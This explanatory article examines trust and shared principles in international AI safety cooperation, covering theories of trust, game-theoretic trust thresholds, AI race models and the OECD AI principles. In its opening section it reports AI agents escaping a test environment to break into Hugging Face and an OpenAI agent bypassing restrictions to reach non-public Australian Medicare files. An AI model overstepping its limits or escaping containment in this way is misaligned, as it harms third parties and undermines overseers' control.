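# Trust and shared principles in international cooperation on AI safety

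## What trust and shared principles mean between states

International cooperation on AI safety is the effort by governments to work together to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whether through misuse, accidents or humans losing control of a system. It includes public declarations, joint tests of AI models, talks between rivals and proposals for treaties. Most of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of companies build, mainly in the United States and China. Governments have a reason to cooperate because a model built in one country can do harm in another. But no world authority can make a state keep a promise about AI, so each government has to judge for itself whether it can trust the others to keep theirs. Governments also need a common idea of what they are promising, and they usually start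 with shared principles.

### Two incidents in 2026

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with many steps on its own, using tools such as a web browser. Mint's *When AI learns to cheat* reports that in July 2026 about 700 agents running on models from the American company OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. It cites an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

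A less dramatic breach a month earlier had affected a foreign government. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the dates. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. When it could not get some of the information, it bypassed the restrictions and reached non-public files behind a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and told the responsible Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese protested to the company about the delay and wanted investigators to find out why Australia's own systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of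 access to patient records.

The known damage was small, but the case matters here because Australia found out from the company, and only when the company chose to write. Australia can investigate at home and threaten legal consequences, but no agreement on AI obliged anyone in the United States to warn it, and no international inspector could have looked at OpenAI's tests beforehand. VOA, the American broadcaster, reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents to each other, but the arrangement covers only those two countries.

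### Anarchy and the security dilemma

States have no government above them to enforce their agreements. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, though they do not mean disorder. The United Nations Security Council can issue orders that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them.

Anarchy creates the security dilemma, in which what one state does to make itself safer can make others less safe, and they respond in kind. If a government speeds up its military AI development because it fears falling behind, its rival cannot easily tell whether it is acting out of fear or ambition. Two states can therefore end up in a race even if both want only security.

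Scholars have long disagreed about how often this happens, and ultimately about whether states can learn to trust each other at all, in a debate that Yoder and Haynes (2020) summarise. Offensive realists, who expect states to compete for power, hold that governments must assume the worst about each other, so even harmless states end up as rivals. Other scholars reply that a harmless state can always find a cooperative gesture that gives up enough to be believable but not so much that it is too dangerous to make.

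### Three accounts of trust

Trust here means the probability a state assigns to another state keeping its side of a bargain when that state could gain by breaking it. Two governments may judge the same partner differently, one putting the probability at nine in ten and the other at four in ten. A government that expects compliance only because inspectors would catch any violation at once is relying on the inspectors rather than trusting its partner. Scholars disagree about where trust comes from, and therefore about what would count as evidence of it.

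Andrew Kydd, an American political scientist and game theorist, treats trust as an estimate of what the other side wants. He describes a trustworthy state as "willing to reciprocate cooperation", while an untrustworthy one "prefers to exploit one's cooperation" (quoted in an essay on E-IR). Governments cannot see each other's preferences, so they have to infer them from conduct. Most conduct is poor evidence, because a state that plans to cheat will also sign declarations and make friendly speeches. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, therefore looks to costly signals, acts that a trustworthy state is much readier to take than an untrustworthy one. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He later applied the idea to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader who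 took a series of dramatic, often unilateral steps to disengage from Europe in the late 1980s. An expansionist leader would not have taken those steps, and in time even very suspicious observers stopped fearing the Soviet Union.

Brian Rathbun, another American political scientist, thinks that an account based on interests leaves something out. In *Before Hegemony*, Rathbun (2011) calls trust of Kydd's kind strategic, because it rests on information about what others stand to gain. He distinguishes it from generalized trust, which is a belief about how trustworthy others are in general and a trait of the person who holds it. He uses the political scientist Eric Uslaner's shorthand, in which strategic trust is "A trusts B to do X" and generalized trust is simply "A trusts".

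Rathbun argues that states can agree to build institutions because some leaders expect good faith from the outset. If states build institutions because they distrust each other, it is hard to explain how they ever agree to one, since a binding commitment already exposes them to bad faith. Mutual defence pledges are even harder to explain this way. The parties promise to act in crises that nobody can foresee and that may never come, so they have no steady exchange of favours through which to learn each other's interests.

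Rathbun looks for two kinds of evidence. He expects leaders in the same situation to choose differently according to their outlook, and he finds this in the American debates over the League of Nations and the United Nations, where only those who expected good faith from partners were willing to commit. He also expects trusting leaders to accept binding commitments without the usual protections, such as exit clauses or a small membership. He also draws on laboratory games in which experimenters ask people beforehand how they expect others to play. Under identical incentives, those who expect cooperation cooperate more, even in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. People with low expectations defect even in an assurance game, where each side prefers joint cooperation to cheating but won't cooperate if it expects the other to cheat.

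The players in those games knew nothing about each other, whereas governments usually know a good deal. In *Anarchical social capital* (2011), Rathbun describes generalized trust as a default that specific information can override, and adds that it may not produce cooperation where a breach would be very damaging. Washington and Beijing have plenty of specific information about each other, much of it unfavourable, and a breach over frontier AI could be very damaging. His account is probably more useful for understanding cooperation among states that are already on decent terms.

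Nicholas Wheeler, a British scholar of international security, argues that the trust that matters most develops between two leaders in person. When leaders of enemy states meet face to face, he says, they can come to care about each other's security and eventually stop calculating the risk of betrayal. He calls this bonded trust, as opposed to the calculative trust of Kydd's models. It requires leaders who can see that the other side may be acting out of fear, and that their own actions may be the cause. Wheeler
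named two observable signs of a bond in his reply to a discussion of his book in *Roundtable XI-4* (Jervis, Stein and colleagues, 2019): statements or documents that show leaders bonding, and the absence of risk calculation between them.

In his own cases, only the American and Soviet leaders at the end of the Cold War reached both bonded trust and an agreement. Prime ministers Atal Bihari Vajpayee of India and Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan came to trust each other, but Pakistan's military leaders then sabotaged the result. Barack Obama and Iran's Ali Khamenei never met. Janice Gross Stein, one of the reviewers, added two cases that count against the theory. Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel disliked each other intensely, yet Sadat's visit to Israel in 1977 opened the way to a peace that has lasted for decades. Donald Trump and Kim Jong-un said they trusted each other in 2018 but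 reached no nuclear agreement at their second summit.

Wheeler answered that Begin had not read the visit as a sign of peaceful intent, and that American mediation was needed to get a treaty. He said that nobody could yet tell whether Trump and Kim had stopped calculating, and that one or both might be faking the bond. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with very little to go on, because the decisive sign is the absence of calculation in leaders' own minds. Van de Wetering's (2018) review of Wheeler's book, *Trusting Enemies*, raises the more practical worry that a bond between two people may not carry over to their officials or successors. For example, George H. W. Bush trusted Gorbachev less than Ronald Reagan had.

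An AI agreement would have to outlast the leaders who signed it, and other governments would need evidence they can observe. Kydd's account fits both requirements best, and the definition above is close to his. The other accounts are still useful, since a general disposition may explain the probability a government starts with before it has any evidence, and a personal bond may explain why a leader takes a rival's gesture seriously when advisers do not. Rathbun would object to treating a general disposition this way, because he regards generalized trust as a moral judgement about other people's integrity, not a rough guess at their interests.

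### From principles to procedures

Shared principles are general statements of what is right or required that several states accept and that leave the detailed rules open. The standard account of how principles relate to rules comes from Stephen Krasner, an American political scientist who edited *International Regimes* (1983). He defined a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which states' expectations converge in a given area. The list runs from the most general, principles, to the most specific, decision-making procedures.

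Principles are beliefs about how the world works and what is right. For example, the governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration at a 2023 AI safety summit in England stated that "many risks arising from AI are inherently international in nature" and that cooperation is the best way to address them. Norms turn such beliefs into rights and obligations, as when the American and Chinese heads of state agreed in November 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

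Rules are precise instructions. A rule on AI incidents would specify which kinds of breach oblige one government to warn another, and within how many days. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would still have to agree on a threshold of this kind. Decision-making procedures settle who decides and how, including which office receives a warning, who rules on a doubtful case, and when the matter goes to heads of government. OpenAI's email to a public mailbox in Canberra illustrates what happens when nobody has arranged this in advance.

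Governments have agreed on the principles and norms given as examples, but the example rules and procedures are largely proposals. Shared principles, as defined here, include both Krasner's principles and his norms. He gave these special weight, arguing that states can revise a regime's rules and procedures and still have the same regime, but if they change its principles or norms, they have a different one.

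### Binding or not, parallel or joint

A treaty legally binds the states that join it. Soft law consists of written international commitments that are not legally binding, such as declarations, ministerial statements and codes of conduct. Under anarchy the difference is smaller than it sounds, because no court can compel a great power to honour a treaty, and most treaties let their members leave. In 2020 the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which gave members the right to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, and Russia left in 2021. Still, a treaty usually has to be ratified nationally, which makes it slower to conclude and more awkward to abandon. Governments can agree soft law in weeks and revise it as the technology changes, but they know their partners can drop it without breaking any law.

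Commitments, whether binding or not, also differ in what the parties do together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, define coordination as acknowledging shared views or pursuing common goals independently and in parallel, and collaboration as pursuing shared goals jointly. Cooperation covers both. They concede that scholars have not settled on these meanings, but the distinction is useful. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses, without any joint effort to act on it. Their example of collaboration is a joint safety testing exercise by the American and British AI Safety Institutes, which are government bodies that evaluate advanced models.

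A legally binding arms treaty may require only coordination, with each side reducing its own arsenal, while two friendly institutes can collaborate closely without a treaty. Collaboration exposes the parties to more risk. Bucknall and colleagues warn that when the partner is a rival, sensitive information may leak, the rival may gain more capability from the work than its partner does, and someone may plant a backdoor in jointly built infrastructure. Coordination avoids most of these risks, but each state has to guess what the other is doing at home.

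### The actors

The United States and China are the leading AI powers, and an agreement on frontier AI without either of them would leave out much of what it was meant to cover. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. The two countries' researchers work together more readily than their governments do. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, and in AI safety China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans. The two governments did not put AI on the agenda for a meeting of their leaders until 2023.

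Middle powers are states that have influence in diplomacy, markets or research but do not lead in frontier AI. Britain, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia are the usual examples, and the European Union often acts alongside them as a bloc. The Medicare breach illustrates how they bear risks from systems they neither build nor supervise. Middle powers have little leverage alone, which is why coalitions attract them. A coalition here is a group of states that commits to common principles or rules, whether or not others join.

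Companies build frontier AI and hold most of the information about it, but they are not parties to agreements between states. A government that makes a promise about frontier AI is mostly promising to make its companies comply. Triolo made this point about incident reporting, arguing that before the United States and China could warn each other, both governments would need domestic systems that require companies to report serious incidents to them. Another government therefore has to ask whether its partner is able to keep an agreement as well as whether it is willing. A sincere government may still be unlikely to keep its promise if it cannot see what its own laboratories are doing. Wheeler, as van de Wetering notes, counts ability as part of trustworthiness, along with intent and integrity.

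International bodies include the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states that drew up an early set of AI principles. They can host talks, gather evidence and draft standards, and they may give a small state a hearing it would not get in Washington or Beijing. None of them can inspect an AI laboratory without the host government's permission.

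## How much trust an agreement needs

If trust is a probability, the amount an agreement requires depends on what a government stands to gain or lose from each outcome. A simple game makes this relationship exact. The payoffs and probabilities in the examples below are illustrative. Nobody has measured what these outcomes are worth to Washington or Beijing, so the examples can show which changes help an agreement, but not how close a real agreement is to holding.

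### The trust threshold

Suppose two states agree not to train AI models beyond a certain level of capability until researchers have better ways of controlling them. Each state can then restrain itself or race. The table gives one state's payoffs, and its rival faces the same ones.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Each state does best if both show restraint and worst if it alone does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are the game's two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither state can do better by changing course alone.

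Let p be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint then earns 4p on average, since it pays 4 with probability p and nothing otherwise. Racing earns 3p + 2(1 − p), which is p + 2. Restraint is the better choice when 4p is greater than p + 2, and so when p is above 2/3. The same threshold, p*, comes straight from the payoffs:

p* = (2 − 0) / ((4 − 3) + (2 − 0)) = 2/3

The term (2 − 0) is what a state loses if it restrains itself while the other state races, and (4 − 3) is what it gains by restraining itself when the other does too. A government that thinks the other state has a nine in ten chance of complying will keep this agreement, but one that thinks the chance is four in ten will race, even though it wants the agreement to succeed.

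Now suppose restraining alone is worth 1 instead of 0, perhaps because the state has kept its laboratories ready to catch up quickly. The threshold falls to (2 − 1) / ((4 − 3) + (2 − 1)), or 1/2. A government with trust of 0.6 would previously have raced but will now comply, even though its partner is no more honest than before.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, made the same kind of comparison for AI companies that must decide how much to invest in safety when a competitor may invest less. They list five factors that favour cooperation. One is high trust, meaning a large p. The other four concern the payoffs:

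- Shared upside: mutual cooperation is worth a lot.
- Low exposure: cooperating alone costs little.
- Low advantage: exploiting a partner's cooperation gains little.
- Shared downside: mutual defection is bad for both sides.

In the assurance game above, a one-point change in any of these four payoffs lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. The effects are equal only because of the numbers used here, but each change would lower the threshold in every assurance game. Shared downside may be the least obvious of the four. A government that expects an all-out race to end badly has less to lose by holding back alone, so it needs less trust.

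Askell and colleagues add that trust and payoffs affect each other. A company that visibly trusts its competitor gives the competitor a reason to trust it in return, and distrust spreads in the same way. They also expect cooperation to be harder when the leaders are close together, because a small cut in safety could then change who wins. They acknowledge that their model treats cooperation as all or nothing and assumes that each side can tell whether the other has complied. The model also needs adjusting before it is applied to states, because courts, regulators and customers can make carelessness less profitable for a company by punishing it, but they have much less power over a government.

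### When cheating pays

In the assurance game, no state wants to cheat a partner that complies. Suppose instead that racing against a restrained rival pays 5, because the lead is worth more to a state than the safety it gives up. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint still earns 4p, but racing earns 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2. Restraint would be better only if p were greater than 2, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Even a government that is certain its partner will comply does better by cheating, so no amount of trust is enough in a single round.

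Repeated play can change this. Suppose both states follow a grim trigger, a rule under which each restrains itself until the other races, and then races for ever. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first round, because it gets 5 instead of 4, but loses 2 in every later round, because it gets 2 instead of 4. If the state gives each round w times the weight of the one before, the later losses add up to 2w/(1 − w). Cheating therefore brings no net gain when w is at least 1/3.

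Trust still matters in the repeated game because mutual racing is also an equilibrium. Suppose a state must choose between the grim trigger and racing in every round. If w is 1/2, its total payoffs are 8 if both sides use the trigger, 7 if it races against a rival that uses the trigger, 4 if both always race, and 2 if it uses the trigger against a rival that always races. This is again an assurance game with a threshold of 2/3. If w is 0.9, the threshold is only about 0.11. Patient governments can therefore cooperate with much less trust, because the loss from one bad round is small compared with the gain from a long run of good ones.

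All of this assumes that the victim notices the cheating after one round and can still respond. If noticing takes two rounds, the required weight rises from 0.33 to about 0.58, and if it takes three, to about 0.69. Fast AI progress makes any delay more serious, because a cheating laboratory gets further ahead in the months before anyone notices. Askell and colleagues suggest that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a one-shot game than a repeated one, which would weaken the incentive to cooperate.

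The chance of a decisive lead weakens restraint even more. Suppose one round of racing has an even chance of giving the cheater a permanent lead, so that it collects 5 in every round and is never punished. The required weight on the future is then 2/3. If the chance of such a lead is two in three or more, restraint fails however patient the parties are.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a much richer version of this problem. Two firms can change their speed of AI development at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capability passes the level that safety research can handle, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms care only about profit, and each earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.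 The paper is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. When the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain a permanent agreement to keep pace with safety research, because either would gain by racing. At intermediate risk, both racing and keeping pace are equilibria, so the firms may race even though both would prefer not to. When the risk is high enough, always racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival does not. Faster safety research tends to favour restraint. In the simplest version of the model, doubling the gap between the speed of safety research and the firms' top speed doubles the risk needed for restraint.

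Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide new models until they deploy them. At intermediate risk, firms then continue to hold back only if the delay between development and deployment is short enough, because a firm that cheats builds up a lead during the delay and keeps it after its rival starts to race. This supports the rough calculation above, and it gives developers a reason to reveal internal progress, provided their rivals do the same. Whether states could monitor each other quickly enough is partly a technical question about detecting cheating.

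### How evidence changes trust

The examples so far assume that each state knows the other's payoffs. In practice, a government may not know whether its rival has the payoffs of an assurance game, like Kydd's trustworthy states, or of a prisoner's dilemma, like his untrustworthy ones. The costly signals Kydd describes help a government tell which type it faces. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a signal should change the government's estimate of the probability that its rival is trustworthy.

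Start with a government that thinks its rival is as likely to be trustworthy as not, a prior of 0.5. The rival then does something costly, such as opening a large data centre to foreign inspectors. Suppose 90% of trustworthy states would do this, but only 30% of untrustworthy ones. Bayes' rule gives

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

If the rival only signs a declaration, which 95% of trustworthy states and 90% of untrustworthy ones would do, the same calculation gives 0.475 / 0.925, or about 0.51. The signature barely changes the probability that the rival is trustworthy, because almost all states of either kind would sign.

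The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two percentages. A trustworthy state is three times as likely as an untrustworthy one to allow the inspection, but only slightly more likely to sign. A rare act can therefore be strong evidence if untrustworthy states almost never take it. A second act as informative as the inspection, and independent of it, would raise trust from 0.75 to 0.9. But a government that started at 0.2 would reach only 0.43 after one such act, so overcoming deep suspicion may take several. If the rival had the chance to open its data centre and declined, trust would fall from 0.5 to about 0.13.

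An untrustworthy state might make a conciliatory gesture to set up a chance to cheat later, if that chance is worth more to it than what it gives up by making the gesture. Rivals can limit this danger by exchanging a series of small concessions, so that each one puts less at risk.

The 0.75 is the probability that the rival is trustworthy, but a trustworthy state will still race if it distrusts the other side. For the overall probability of restraint to exceed 2/3, a trustworthy rival would have to show restraint with probability above 8/9. Two well-meaning governments can therefore fail to cooperate because each doubts that the other trusts it, so reassurance usually has to go in both directions.

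In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes test Kydd's model with human players in a laboratory and report strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. This is useful evidence about how people reason, but it does not establish what percentages to use for real governments. Those would have to come from history, where comparable cases are few and each is open to argument.

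### Does knowing a rival's progress help?

Openness between rivals may be dangerous, even if it gives them evidence on which to base trust. In the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams are more likely to cause a disaster when they know more about each other's capabilities and their own.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between zero and some maximum, with every level equally likely. It then chooses a safety level once, from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. With no enmity, a rival's success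 is as good as the team's own, and with full enmity, it is as bad as a disaster. The teams make no agreements, and each chooses its best response to the others.

For two teams with full enmity and a maximum capability of 2, the paper's formulas give a zero probability of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, even its own. The probability is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if everyone knows everything. A team that doesn't know how its capability compares with its rival's cannot tell whether cutting safety is worthwhile, whereas a leader that can see a rival close behind knows it must cut safety to stay ahead.

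The ranking can change when enmity is low and taking risks matters more than skill, with full openness becoming safer than each team knowing only its own capability. With enmity and maximum capability both at 0.5, the risk is 67% under full openness and 78% when teams know only their own capability. Complete ignorance is still the safest, at 50%, but it is hardly an option for governments that already follow each other's published models.

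The model's result is about knowing how capable a rival is, not whether it is keeping a promise. The model contains no promises, and nobody in it can react to a rival's cheating. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust when teams need an agreement. In practice the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate, because an inspector who checks whether a laboratory is holding back will probably learn how advanced it is. An agreement between close and hostile rivals may therefore need checks that show whether each side is complying but reveal little else.

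Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that Armstrong's race happens in a single step, so it doesn't address whether rivals can observe each other's behaviour. They study two firms that each develop a dangerous technology until choosing to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point in every equilibrium, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If the firms learn of each other's stopping too slowly, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

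They then add distrust. Each firm thinks its rival may be a type that will never stop. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever. This is close to the simple threshold above, except that intermediate trust makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

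More openness does not always help. When a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it may prefer to wait and stop second. If the firms have an intermediate level of trust, a moderate improvement in detection can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and a further improvement can restore it. This is an argument for states to agree to stop at the same time, and to monitor each other quickly enough that none gains by waiting.

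*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) extends the one-step race by having firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and increases the risk. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Even competitors who all see the danger may therefore need something to bind them. The paper finds that commitment devices, which tie a firm to a course of action in advance, can help in some circumstances.

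### The relative gains objection

All these calculations assume that a state cares about its own payoff, not whether its rival is doing better. Realists think this is a mistake. Joseph Grieco, an American political scientist, argued in 1988 that states under anarchy may refuse a deal that benefits them if it benefits a rival more, because the rival could later use its extra gains against them.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry weight, and concludes that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. The same subtraction can be applied to the assurance game above. If each state subtracts a tenth of its rival's payoff from its own, the trust threshold rises from 2/3 to about 0.78. If each subtracts more than a quarter, racing against a restrained rival becomes more attractive than mutual restraint,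 and the game turns into a prisoner's dilemma. The objection therefore matters even if states care only moderately about relative gains.

Duncan Snidal and Robert Keohane gave the best-known replies. Snidal showed in 1991 that relative gains block cooperation mainly when there are only two states and they care about little else. When there are more, a state that refuses a good deal with one rival falls behind all the others that make deals. Keohane accepted that states sometimes worry about relative gains, but argued that this depends on the circumstances. The worry is serious when few states are involved and when one of them could later use its advantage to threaten the others.

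Frontier AI fits those circumstances rather well, because two states lead and both see military uses for the technology. Snidal's reply is therefore weaker here than for trade among many countries, and Keohane's conditions support Grieco's argument. Askell and colleagues list an unwarranted focus on relative gains among the misconceptions that AI developers should correct. That may be good advice for companies, but a government facing a nuclear-armed rival has better reasons to focus on them.

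Loss of control is a large exception to the concern about relative gains, because neither state gains on the other if an AI system escapes human control and causes a global disaster. Relative gains also matter more for some agreements than for others. A promise to warn each other about dangerous incidents shifts the balance of power very little, but a cap on capabilities could lock in the leader's advantage, which would give the state behind good reason to object.

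### Which game is the AI race?

In an assurance game, governments need to convince each other that they will comply. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would also have to change the payoffs or rely on future retaliation.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task) is an assurance game. They start from racing supporters' belief that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they say, a rival might go to war to stop the project, and losing control of such a powerful system would threaten the state that built it. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democracy. On these assumptions, each state should prefer mutual restraint to winning.

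The argument is effective against people who accept its premises, but it may still require a great deal of trust. In one of the paper's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of a catastrophic loss of control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China going ahead below 10%, which is a trust threshold of 0.9.

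Other conclusions depend heavily on the chosen payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also arrives at an assurance game, but only after raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which both players do better in each round if both are unsafe. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better for both when the risk of disaster is above about 13%.

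*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. What each state should do depends on how bad it thinks losing control would be, how large the leader's advantage is, how much the winner gains, and how certain the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both consider a loss of control bad enough, they pause without needing to trust each other. If they fear it much less, they race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, they sometimes face an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause only if it expects the other to pause too. Under other conditions, the leader pauses while the state behind it races to catch up.

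This seems the most convincing answer because it explains why careful authors disagree. They make different assumptions about the danger and the benefits of winning, and the evidence does not yet settle either question. It also means that two governments can see themselves as playing different games. If either Washington or Beijing thinks a loss of control would be ruinous and the other thinks it unlikely, the more worried government may be ready to cooperate when the other is not. Sharing evidence about the danger could then help an agreement more than assurances of good faith, since a government that comes to fear the race has less reason to cheat.

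The amount of trust an agreement needs may also depend on the AI issue. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI models behave in strategic situations, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Governments that do not trust each other enough to limit their most capable models might still trust each other enough to share safety methods or report accidents, where a partner has less to gain by cheating.

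## What shared principles add

The trust thresholds above assume that both governments know what counts as restraint. Shared principles can help define it and may change governments' behavior in several other ways, even if nobody can enforce them. Each of these effects depends on conditions that AI only partly meets.

### An obvious place to stop

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go in New York to meet someone they could not contact. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. People gave these answers because they expected others to give them. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that enemies also rely on focal points when they limit a war without a formal agreement.

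In an assurance game, a shared principle can give a government reason to expect restraint from its rival. If both have publicly named the same line, each knows where the other expects it to stop. Schelling thought such lines work best when they mark a difference in kind. "No nuclear weapons" is easier to hold to than "only small ones", because once a state has used a small one there is no obvious next place to stop. The American and Chinese statement on human control of nuclear weapons has this advantage, since either a human or a machine decides on their use, though an officer who approves whatever a computer recommends would blur the line.

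Limits on frontier AI have no natural boundary, because capability grows by degrees. Legislators have instead used round numbers for training computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Both numbers stand out because they are round, but they differ by a factor of ten, and nothing in the science favours either. Agreeing on a focal point such as a round number also doesn't help in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, because each side still gains by exceeding the limit.

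### Common terms and the OECD principles

Two governments that agree to the same red line may still interpret it differently. Suppose a government thinks there is a 90% chance that its partner will keep a promise as the partner understands it, but only a 70% chance that the partner understands it the same way. The probability of getting the conduct it expects is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, just below the 2/3 needed in the assurance game. If clearer wording raises the 70% to 80%, the probability rises to 0.72, and the agreement can hold even though the partner is no more honest than before.

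Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, argued that governments could realistically agree on one definition of AI, and that how far they could cooperate later would depend on having one. The OECD had already begun work on common terms. In May 2018 one of its committees agreed to form an expert group, which had more than 50 members and met four times. The OECD Council adopted the result in May 2019 as the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

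The Recommendation contains five principles:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The OECD's AI principles come with five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and jobs. The text isn't legally binding, but the OECD expects governments that adhere to it to do their best to carry it out. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, Russia and India, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD text. China had thus endorsed principles that originated in an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, 13 months after the OECD decided to form its expert group on AI.

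The OECD originally defined an AI system as a machine that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. This definition did not fit chatbots well, so in November 2023 the OECD widened it to include systems that generate content and systems whose objectives are only implicit. In May 2024 it revised its AI principles, and governments added language on misinformation and the environment. The change most relevant to AI safety was an agreement that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

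Lawmakers have often borrowed the OECD's definition of AI. The US Congress used a close version of the 2019 wording in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, both from 2024, and California's 2025 law closely follow the 2023 wording. A company that operates in both the EU and California therefore faces nearly the same test of whether its product counts as AI.

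This convergence is real but limited to language. A definition determines which systems a law covers, not what their developers must do. The American act of 2020 and the European act define AI in similar words, but the American one mainly organises research, while the European one imposes duties on companies. Under the safety principle, systems should pose no "unreasonable" risks, but the OECD left each government to judge what is reasonable. Brookings noted that differences remained even among like-minded governments, and expected the hard work to begin when they had to trade one principle off against another, for instance when a more accurate system is harder to explain.

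A 2024 report to the OECD Council concluded that adhering governments were implementing the Council's Recommendation on AI and found it a useful reference for national policy. The OECD was assessing its own work, however, and a government can implement a principle by publishing a strategy without making any laboratory safer. Showing an effect on safety would require evidence that developers test more carefully or cause fewer accidents because of the Recommendation.

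### Critics abroad and at home

Once a government has accepted a principle, others can compare its conduct with it. Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states that consider themselves law-abiding. It looks for evidence of norms in the excuses governments make. For example, when the United States explained why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, it revealed that it recognised a developing norm against them, since it would otherwise have had no need to justify their use.

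The Medicare breach shows the limit of this kind of pressure. Australia and the United States, both OECD members, have accepted the organisation's principles, under which those who run AI systems should be accountable for them and disclose information responsibly. Prime Minister Albanese could complain about OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach, but he couldn't name a deadline the company had missed, because the principles contain none. Similarly, Finnemore and Sikkink say that building a norm into specific rules helps it spread, partly by making clear what counts as a violation.

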